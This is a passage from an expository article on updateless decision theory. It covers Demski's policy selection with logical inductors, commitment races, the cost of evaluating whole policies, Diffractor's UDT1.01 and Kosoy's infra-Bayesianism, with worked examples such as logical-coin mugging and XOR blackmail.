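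Later reasoning can still affect the decision, because a policy can be to act on the later prices. A simple contrast to the logical-coin mugging is a choice between a fixed $60 and a ticket that pays $100 if the digit is odd. On the early day, the market prices "the digit is odd" at 0.5 and assigns a high probability to the answer being known by day n.

| Policy | Value in the mugging | Value in the choice of $60 or the ticket |
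|---|---|---|
| Ignore the later prices and take the better option now | $4,950 | $60 |
| Do whatever the later prices recommend | $0 | $80 |

In the second game, an agent that follows the later prices gets $100 half the time and $60 half the time, for an average of $80. In the mugging, that agent refuses whenever Omega asks, so Omega never awards the prize. An agent guided by the early market therefore waits for the digit in the second game and disregards it in the mugging.

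Drescher's problem works out in much the same way. Demski lets the agent run the inductor for longer than the predictor does. The contrast between computing time and strong axioms disappears here, because an inductor that runs for long enough learns to trust stronger proof systems. If the policy is chosen early enough, the predictor has time to repeat the computation and find out which policy was chosen. A policy of taking one box then leads to a full box, and the early market's prices reflect this because the predictor's action is still uncertain at that stage.

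The best policy depends on how the predictor responds. Suppose it puts $1,000,000 in the box whenever it predicts at least a 95% chance that the agent will take one box. A policy that takes one box with 96% probability gets the $1,000,000 and sometimes the extra $1,000, for an average of $1,000,040. If the predictor instead puts in $1,000,000 multiplied by its probability that the agent takes one box, each percentage-point drop in that probability loses the agent $10,000 and gains it only $10 on average, so the agent should always take one box.

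The method also applies to other problems, such as XOR blackmail. In this problem, a predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: a rare disaster has happened, or the agent will pay on receiving the letter. Say the disaster has a 1% chance and costs $1,000,000. An agent that refuses loses $10,000 on average. An agent that pays loses the same $10,000 on average to the disaster, plus $990 because it gets the letter in the other 99% of cases. An early market gives no reason to pay. After the letter arrives, paying can look attractive, because agents that pay after getting it never turn out to have had the disaster.

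In the other problem, a creator wants someone to plant flowers. The creator studies an agent's code and runs it only after establishing that the agent will plant them. Planting is a nuisance for the agent, but better than never having existed. If the agent already knows that it exists, it can see no reason to plant. If it chooses a policy before working that out, it has a reason to plant, because the creator will run it only if it does. Demski notes that this method fails if the agent knows from the beginning, through its sense data or its axioms, that it exists.

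Policy selection may also help copies of an agent coordinate. A UDT1.1 agent wins Dai's coordination game because both runs do the same calculation and so settle on the same policy. If one run has more computing time than the other, their calculations may differ and lead to different policies. But if both runs consult the market on the same early day, they will still choose the same policy.

The early market uses ordinary conditioning, and it links the agent's policy to the prediction because it has done little computing so far. Some of those links disappear when the inductor runs for longer. Demski concluded that each amount of computing gives its own account of what would follow if the agent acted differently. No single account is the correct one, although some have most of the properties people want.

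### When should the early stage stop?

Demski called the method "just a dirty trick" because it doesn't specify how to choose f. The early market has to run long enough for its beliefs to be sensible, but stop before it learns anything the agent would be better off ignoring.

Suppose a market can price the consequences of Omega's rules reasonably well by day 40 and calculates the digit on day 1,000. The agent can use the market's prices from any day in between. On day 10, the market might price "the digit is odd" at 0.005 for no good reason. Paying would then appear to be worth −$49.50, and the agent would refuse. If Omega picks a digit that the market can calculate by day 20, no day is suitable. Demski accepted this as a real trade-off, since an agent that pays on easier logical coins has to rely on a cruder market.

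The agent also has to pick one stopping day that works well for every fact, before it has thought much about any of them. The best day for one digit may be far too late for another, or too early for a problem with complicated rules.

The long-run guarantees of logical induction don't help with this. If f grows slowly, the agent disregards more, but the good behaviour takes longer to appear. For example, if f(n) is the logarithm of n to base 2, the agent still uses the day-20 market on day one million and doesn't use the day-50 market until about day 10^15.

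The growth of the list of policies also causes a problem, apart from the computation needed to go through it. If the list grows too fast, most of its estimates are poor, and the policy with the highest estimate is likely to be one that the market overrates. If the list grows slowly enough, a trader can profit by betting against all the policies near the top, which corrects the error. Demski thought a suitable rate existed but did not work it out.

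Readers of Demski's post suggested ways to avoid choosing a stopping day. Stuart Armstrong asked whether the agent could look for muggings at the start and decide what to do as soon as it found one. Demski answered that the inductor's first beliefs are too poor to recognise a mugging. Richard Ngo suggested having an even earlier market decide how to use the early one. Another reader objected that each extra level gives more protection against learning too much but relies on a less informed market. This reader thought the trade-off could not be removed in general, because the agent would already have to know which information to update on. It could find that out only by thinking for a long time, and so updating on a great deal, or by starting with lucky beliefs.

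That seems right about a rule meant to work for every possible problem, but there may still be a rule that works in the situations an agent is likely to meet. Demski's reply to Ngo also suggests this, since Demski would like to respect human intuitions about which facts an agent should be updateless about. He said that an agent that updates too little might give up control to beings that people don't think exist, while one that updates too much might miss chances to cooperate with others who reason as it does.

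Policy selection fails on at least one problem, Troll Bridge, no matter when it stops. The agent proves that crossing would end in an explosion and so never crosses. A market on an early enough day hasn't found this proof, but the proof has a fixed length and f(n) has to keep growing for the agent's beliefs to improve, so the early market eventually finds it. Paul Christiano doubted the argument in the comments and proposed testing it on a market in which a trader with 90% of the money wants to cross. Demski expected that trader to go bankrupt once the inductor proved that crossing was bad, though he agreed that the argument needed more careful checking.

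An agent that stops on a well-chosen day is still committed to one policy. That policy may be sophisticated enough to examine alternatives and copy the better ones, but this is not guaranteed. Demski would have preferred an agent that could keep thinking about which policy to use without conflicting with its earlier self, and he doubted that policy selection would produce one.

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) suggests building a model of logical dependence from an inductor's earlier prices, which also requires choosing how early a day to take them from. Prices from too early a day show links that don't exist, but the links disappear from the prices once the facts are settled.

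### Racing to commit

If several agents choose their policies this way, each may want to stop thinking before the others do. Take the game of Chicken, with these payoffs for two players who can each push or yield:

| | Other yields | Other pushes |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| You push | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

Suppose your first guess is that the other player will yield with probability 0.9. Pushing is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5, and yielding is worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8. If you think for longer, you may work out that the other player has already committed to pushing. You would then yield and get 0, because you would lose 10 by pushing. But if the other player can foresee that you will work this out and yield, that gives them a reason to commit. So you may prefer to commit to pushing now, based on your first guess, but if the other player reasons the same way, you both lose 10.

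This is known as the commitment races problem. In *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*, Dai lists it as an unsolved problem and says that it "extends into logical time". Logical time is measured by how much reasoning an agent has done, not by a clock. If you can work out what I would conclude after very little thought, my conclusion affects you as an announcement would, even if we both start thinking at the same moment. Even considering my incentives tells you something about what I will do, and you may wish you hadn't found out. Dai adds that it isn't clear how to make the most obvious idea of logical updatelessness work.

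Policy selection seems to make the race worse. A forum participant who had proposed a similar theory, UDT2, in 2011 saw that it could lead to an arms race among people building AIs. Each builder would want to give the first stage less time than would otherwise be best, so that their AI committed sooner and the others had to adapt to it. Very early commitments are also the most likely to rest on nonsense.

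Demski thought that two agents using his method might do well in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Each could cooperate with a probability slightly above its estimate of the other's probability of cooperating, so that both estimates climb towards 1. He noted that this isn't stable, because each agent would gain by cooperating slightly less. He also expected things to change dramatically if the agents used different stopping days.

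### Can an agent learn everything and then choose what to use?

Soto, who had worked with Demski on logical updatelessness, argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (February 2024) that the conflict between learning and committing is fundamental. According to Soto, an agent can't avoid it by learning everything and then deciding which parts to act on, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned, so other players could exploit it in the same way. If the decision didn't depend on what the agent had learned, the agent would just be following its original policy.

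Soto worried mainly about very capable future AIs. Soto thought it unlikely that most of them would settle on the same degree of updatelessness, because their early beliefs might differ and each would decide what to commit to based on those beliefs. People sometimes assume instead that such systems will all be updateless and will therefore cooperate easily.

Yudkowsky objected in the comments that updatelessness has nothing to do with fearing information. An updateless agent reacts to what it learns as its past self would have wanted. It should need to stay ignorant only if another agent goes out of its way to punish it for knowing something. On this account, a player in the logical-coin mugging can calculate the digit, see that it is even, and pay anyway.

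Soto agreed, and said that describing agents as scared of learning had been a simplification. The agent has to use its early beliefs to decide which actions should depend on which information. If two agents start with different beliefs, they may choose policies that clash. Yudkowsky's description fits an agent whose past self could survey everything the agent might later learn. Garrabrant argued that when an agent has limited computing, its past self is less capable and has to guess.

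Soto also doubted that greater intelligence would solve the problem by itself. As a Go player improves, it gets easier for them to beat a human but not to beat a copy of themselves. Soto thought that reaching a good bargain is more like playing against a copy, because each party gets better both at finding agreements and at taking advantage of them. Soto allowed that agents might learn which kinds of reasoning are usually safe, and that they might avoid the worst races if they learned this early enough.

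Another commenter proposed giving up logical updatelessness. Under this proposal, an agent should ignore its observations when it chooses a policy but always accept the results of its own calculations. M could then use its whole budget, and thinking clearly would never put the agent at a disadvantage. In a commitment race, each agent would at least keep thinking about what the other was going to do.

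Such an agent refuses to pay in the logical-coin mugging once it knows the digit is even, and it takes both boxes after simulating Drescher's predictor. The commenter accepted these losses, doubting that logical-coin muggings would be common, and thought an agent could make a separate commitment when it saw one coming. Soto answered that bargaining often has the same structure as the mugging, and that there may be no sharp line between observing and calculating. The agent would also have to make the separate commitment before doing the calculation, so it would again have to decide how long to think before committing.

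## Can an agent afford to evaluate whole policies?

Suppose an agent's input is a string of 10 binary digits, so there are 1,024 possible inputs, and it has two possible outputs. A UDT1 agent considers only the input it has received, so it calls the mathematical intuition function, M, for just two outputs. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies, each of which assigns an output to every possible input, so there are 2^1024 policies, or about 1.8 × 10^308.

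Even if the agent could call M a billion billion times a second, it would need more than 10^290 seconds to evaluate every policy, and the universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Each extra binary digit in the input squares the number of policies. So UDT1.1 avoids the coordination failure that led Dai to propose it, but no agent can carry it out by listing policies.

A cleverer search won't help if the world can respond to policies in any way. A predictor might reward one exact pattern of 1,024 outputs and punish every other. Unless M can infer the pattern from the predictor's code, testing a policy reveals only whether it is the right one. In the forum sequence *UDT1.01*, the pseudonymous Diffractor looks for a version of the theory that a computer might one day run, and concludes that further progress needs assumptions about which worlds the agent will face.

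### The urn

Dai's urn, with five red and five white balls, is a small enough example to show how an agent can reduce its computation. The agent's score is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn, summed over the ten draws. In the sample run in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the agent always gives red a probability equal to the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, and its total score is −7.98. The total is the same for every order of colours, because the probabilities it gives to the colours drawn always multiply to 1/252, where 252 is the number of possible orders.

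An agent that can deduce this rule hardly needs to search. Dai's fallback of trying random rules is already slow with ten balls. The agent may face any of 671 colour histories, and a rule needs a prediction for each. If a rule's predictions are random numbers between 0 and 1, its expected score is about −14.4, compared with −10 for a rule that always predicts 0.5.

Random trials scale badly because nearly all random policies are mediocre. Take the agent with 1,024 inputs, and suppose each input has one right output. A random policy gets about half of them right, and its chance of getting even 60% right is less than one in ten billion. Finding a policy that gets them all right would take about 2^1024 tries on average, no better than going through the list.

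Even an agent that missed the general rule could simplify the urn problem in another way. Its predictions don't affect which balls come out, and the average score is a sum with a separate term for each history. The agent can therefore work out each of the 671 predictions separately, improving its prediction after "red, red" without considering what it would say after "white".

### Deciding only the present action

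Nesov wanted agents in general to suppose only what they do at the current moment. An agent with two possible actions then needs M's answer for only two suppositions, and nobody ever searches through policies. He wrote that the agent's strategy "mostly exists in the environment".

This saves less computation than it appears to, because M still has to predict what the agent does on the other 1,023 inputs, and the agent's run on each of those inputs tries to predict this one. M could use a rough estimate, such as that the agent pays in about nine out of ten cases like this, but its evaluation of the present action would then be only as accurate as that estimate.

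Regardless of how much computation this approach needs, Dai had already dropped it because it can't reliably coordinate even two copies of an agent. Each copy may choose well given what it expects the other to do, but the two choices may still be bad in combination.

Games with imperfect recall, in which a player forgets some of what they knew or did, show how much harder it is to find the best combination. Such games can also describe one program running in several places, where no run has the information the others have. Choosing a strategy before the game begins is then much like choosing a UDT1.1 policy. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the player has the entire game written out as a tree with a payoff at each end, so M would have nothing left to estimate. The paper shows that deciding whether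 any strategy reaches a given expected payoff is still NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. This is true even if the player has only two actions at each decision point and no path through the tree is longer than four steps. With perfect recall, a computer can find the best strategy for one player quickly.

Tewolde and colleagues also study a weaker standard, in which the player can't gain by changing one action while keeping the rest of the strategy fixed. The expected payoff is a polynomial in the probabilities of the actions, and the strategies that meet this standard are points where a gradient method, which repeatedly nudges the probabilities uphill, can come to rest. In their running example the payoff is

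5LRX + RY,

where L, C and R are the probabilities of three actions at one decision point, and X and Y are the probabilities of two actions at another. (L and R multiply because the player can pass the first point twice without remembering.) A player who always chooses R and Y gets 1, and no change at a single decision point improves on that. But a player who mixes L and R equally and always chooses X gets 5 × ½ × ½ = 1.25.

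*Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) extends the comparison to several players. Strategies that meet the weaker standard remain relatively easy to find, although no known fast method always finds one to high precision. The paper raises the question of whether the reasoning behind this standard better suits agents with limited computing power.

### Worlds where decisions don't interact

In a sequence of posts, Diffractor looks for worlds in which an agent can safely decide one thing at a time. At each of n steps, the agent receives an observation and then acts. The probability of the next observation may depend on the agent's whole policy, because the world may contain predictors.

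Suppose for simplicity that there are two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1. Let p(h) be the probability that the agent takes action 1 after history h. The world is locally affine if, after every history b, the probability that the next observation is 1 has the form

c + Σ m_b(h) · p(h), summed over all histories h.

Each decision then contributes separately, with no terms that multiply two decisions together. The number m_b(h) is the signed influence of the decision at h on the observation after b. If it is 0.03, switching from action 0 to action 1 at h makes observation 1 three percentage points more likely after b. If it is negative, the switch makes observation 1 less likely. The influence measure of b gives the size of each influence without its sign.

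For example, suppose Omega deals the agent one of three cards at random. On card 1 or card 2 it asks for $30. On card 3 it awards $100 with probability 0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2b, where a and b are the probabilities that the agent pays on cards 1 and 2. The agent's decisions on those cards therefore have influences of 0.5 and 0.2 on the prize. Its expected gain in dollars is

⅓ × [−30a − 30b + 100(0.1 + 0.5a + 0.2b)] = ⅓ × (10 + 20a − 10b).

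Paying helps on card 1 and hurts on card 2, regardless of what the agent does on the other card. The agent can therefore find the best policy, which is worth $10, by making two separate comparisons. With 1,024 cards of this kind, it would need 1,024 comparisons.

Local affineness also reduces how much the agent needs to know about the world. Diffractor gives approximate formulas, which come to the following for ten steps with two actions and two observations:

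| What the agent keeps track of | Numbers needed |
|---|---|
| How every policy affects every observation | about 4 × 10^311 |
| How each decision affects each observation | about 4 million |
| How each decision affects present expected utility | about 2,000 |

The last row also assumes that an agent at the start needn't know exactly how a later decision will turn out. For instance, it may have found that refusing to reveal secrets tends to work out well, without being able to say in which situations. Even the figure in this row doubles with every extra step, so for 100 steps it exceeds 10^30. Diffractor suggests treating similar futures as one, but doesn't have a principled way to group them.

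### How long do early commitments bind?

An agent that commits to a policy at the start may be stuck with the bad judgement it had then. Influence measures can show how often this would happen.

If the formula for the next observation gives a valid probability for every policy, the sizes of the influences on that observation can't add up to more than 1. Observation 1 is most likely when the agent takes action 1 wherever the influence is positive and action 0 wherever it is negative, and least likely when every action is reversed. The difference between these two probabilities is the sum of the sizes of the influences, and two probabilities can't differ by more than 1. The combination-lock world exceeds this limit because each of its 1,024 decisions can determine the observation.

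In Diffractor's rough test for whether to defer to the early commitment, the agent compares how likely it was to reach its present situation with how much its decision there influences the first observation. Suppose the stakes are similar and the agent had a 10% chance of getting here. If the influence is 0.03, the agent should mostly try to make things go well from here on. If the influence is 0.3, what an early predictor expects of the agent matters more.

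The agent defers only where the influence is larger than the probability. The expected number of times it defers is the sum of the probabilities of all such situations, which can't exceed the sum of the influences, which is at most 1. So in these worlds an agent expects to defer to its first self at most once on average, however long it runs. But in a history that the agent thought very unlikely, it might go on deferring indefinitely.

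### When decisions do interact

Now change one rule of the card game. Omega awards the $100 only if it predicts that the agent would pay on both cards, so the probability of the prize is ab. The expected gain is

⅓ × (−30a − 30b + 100ab).

Paying on card 1 now changes the expected gain by ⅓ × (100b − 30), which is positive only if b is more than 0.3. An agent that thinks it would probably refuse on card 2 therefore refuses on card 1, and by the same reasoning refuses on card 2, so it gets nothing. If it had started out expecting to pay, it would have paid on both cards, for an average gain of $13.33. UDT1.1 compares all four policies directly and finds that paying on both cards is best.

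Diffractor extends the method to such worlds by starting from a guess about the agent's policy and using calculus to measure the effect of a small change to it. If the agent expects to pay on both cards, ab is close to a + b − 1. This approximation works for small changes, but it gives a "probability" of −1 when a and b are both 0. The two influences now add up to 2, so the limit on early commitments no longer applies.

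Decisions can interact even when every probability is affine. In Diffractor's Surprise Game, the agent can take a safe reward of 0.5 or fight a monster. It gets 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if the monster is prepared. The monster is prepared with probability p, which is also the probability that the agent fights. The expected utility is

0.5(1 − p) + p(1 − p) = 0.5 + 0.5p − p².

The square appears because the agent's probability of fighting multiplies the monster's chance of being unprepared. The best value of p is ¼, which gives an expected utility of 0.5625, compared with 0.5 for always staying safe and 0 for always fighting.

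The agent can do well here without randomising. It calculates which action it would gain from taking slightly more often, and takes that action. It fights if it expects to fight less than a quarter of the time, and stays safe if it expects to fight more often than that. A logical inductor that learned to predict this agent would settle on a price near ¼, as it does for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below ¼. Over many rounds, the agent would fight about a quarter of the time.

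Diffractor hopes that this kind of hill-climbing will usually reach a good policy, since gradient methods work well for neural networks despite the lack of a general guarantee. It may do so in many worlds, but in the second card game, two decisions are enough to trap the agent. The agent might escape by briefly comparing complete policies for a few decisions that it suspects are linked, but it would first have to identify those decisions.

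### What UDT1.01 would compute

The sequence builds towards an algorithm, also called UDT1.01, that chooses one action at a time from estimates like these. A policy is usually defined as a table of responses to observations, but an agent also responds to the results of its own calculations. Adding those results would make the table much larger, and filling it in would require further calculations whose results weren't in it.

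An agent using UDT1.01 leaves them out and responds to them as they come. It estimates an action's ordinary effects on the future using its current beliefs. It estimates effects on earlier predictions using the beliefs of the past self who stood to be affected, and effects on worlds that its observations have ruled out using the beliefs of the latest self who didn't yet know which way things would go. In the card game, an agent holding card 1 would estimate its influence on the prize from what it believed just before the deal. UDT1.01 also includes a correction for cases where an earlier self expected its later self to misjudge the consequences.

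Diffractor reports that, whatever mixture of algorithms the agent runs after a given history, running UDT1.01 slightly more often does at least as well as running any rival slightly more often. This optimality result covers only small changes to what the agent already does, so it doesn't show that the agent escapes from a bad combination such as refusing both cards. Diffractor also calls its assumptions worryingly strong. The algorithm was planned for the eighth of ten posts, but in December 2025 the page for *UDT1.01* listed only the first five.

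The fifth post discusses where the estimates come from. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to a limited list of statements each day, all at once. But the agent needs a market that can estimate any one of exponentially many quantities when it is needed, such as how paying in a certain situation would affect expected utility.

Diffractor's solution resembles a hotel with infinitely many floors, with statements of length n on floor n. Traders start on the first floor with their money. On each floor they can bet, leave some money there for the next day, and carry the rest upstairs. Their bets may depend only on prices from the same floor or lower ones, and from the same day or earlier. Each floor has finitely many statements, so the market can find that floor's prices once it has the prices for the floors below, and it can ignore the floors above. It can therefore work out later what the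 price of a long statement would have been on an early day.

This also suggests how long an agent should think before a logical-coin mugging. It could think for a time proportional to the length of the question. That is much too short to calculate the trillionth digit of pi, so the agent would probably pay if Omega used that digit. But it is long enough to see that 206,892,346 is even, so the agent would refuse if Omega asked it to pay because that number is even.

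The hotel has its own drawbacks. Prices on low floors can't respond to prices on high ones, which rules out some of the bets that would bring the market's present estimates into line with its later ones. Prices on very distant floors may be nonsense. Traders can also push a price to an extreme with very little money, so the market could overrate the influence of many decisions and tie the agent to its early commitments after all. Diffractor thought auctions might prevent this, because a trader would have to put down a substantial sum to claim that a decision is important, but hadn't worked out how to run them. Diffractor also couldn't get UDT1.01 to work with a logical inductor supplying its estimates.

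### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe fully. A hypothesis in this theory is a convex set of probability distributions, meaning a set that contains every mixture of its members. For example, a hypothesis might require every second bit in a sequence to be 0 and leave the other bits unconstrained. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected utility over the set.

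In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy explained how this leads an agent to the policy that UDT recommends. The agent's hypothesis lets the predictor predict anything, but treats a false prediction as leading to infinite utility. The agent will never see a good predictor fail, so nothing it observes contradicts this. In Counterfactual Mugging the values are:

| | Agent gives | Agent refuses |
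|---|---|---|
| Omega predicts giving | 4,950 | infinite |
| Omega predicts refusing | infinite | 0 |
| Worst case | 4,950 | 0 |

The worst case is always one in which Omega is right, so the agent gives. (A neater version replaces the infinite utility with an empty set of distributions, which represents something impossible.)

The theory also lets an agent update without changing which policy it prefers. After the coin lands heads, the agent keeps two extra numbers for each possible prediction: the probability of reaching this point, which is ½, and the contribution from the tails run, which is 5,000 if Omega predicted giving and 0 otherwise. Giving is then worth 5,000 − ½ × 100 = 4,950, as it was before the toss.

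Kosoy claimed that this is the first fully formal version of updateless decision theory and that it covers a very large class of problems. The class excludes problems where the outcome depends on what the agent would do in a situation with probability zero. In one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the predictor fills the first box only if it expects that the agent, on seeing that box full, would leave behind the $1,000 in the second. If it wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the first box empty. The agent then never sees that box full, so nothing it does can show that the prediction was false, and the worst case includes this mistake.

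These claims are about which policy is right, and they don't provide a way to find it with little computation. The update rule reduces the rest of the world to two numbers, but calculating them can require knowing what the agent does elsewhere. In the second card game, an agent holding card 1 would still need to know its choice on card 2. Kosoy said in the interview that they had bounds on how much an agent loses while it learns, but only for toy settings. She hoped that, under some assumptions, a logic based on the theory would be easier to compute with than classical logic, but they hadn't proved anything about that.
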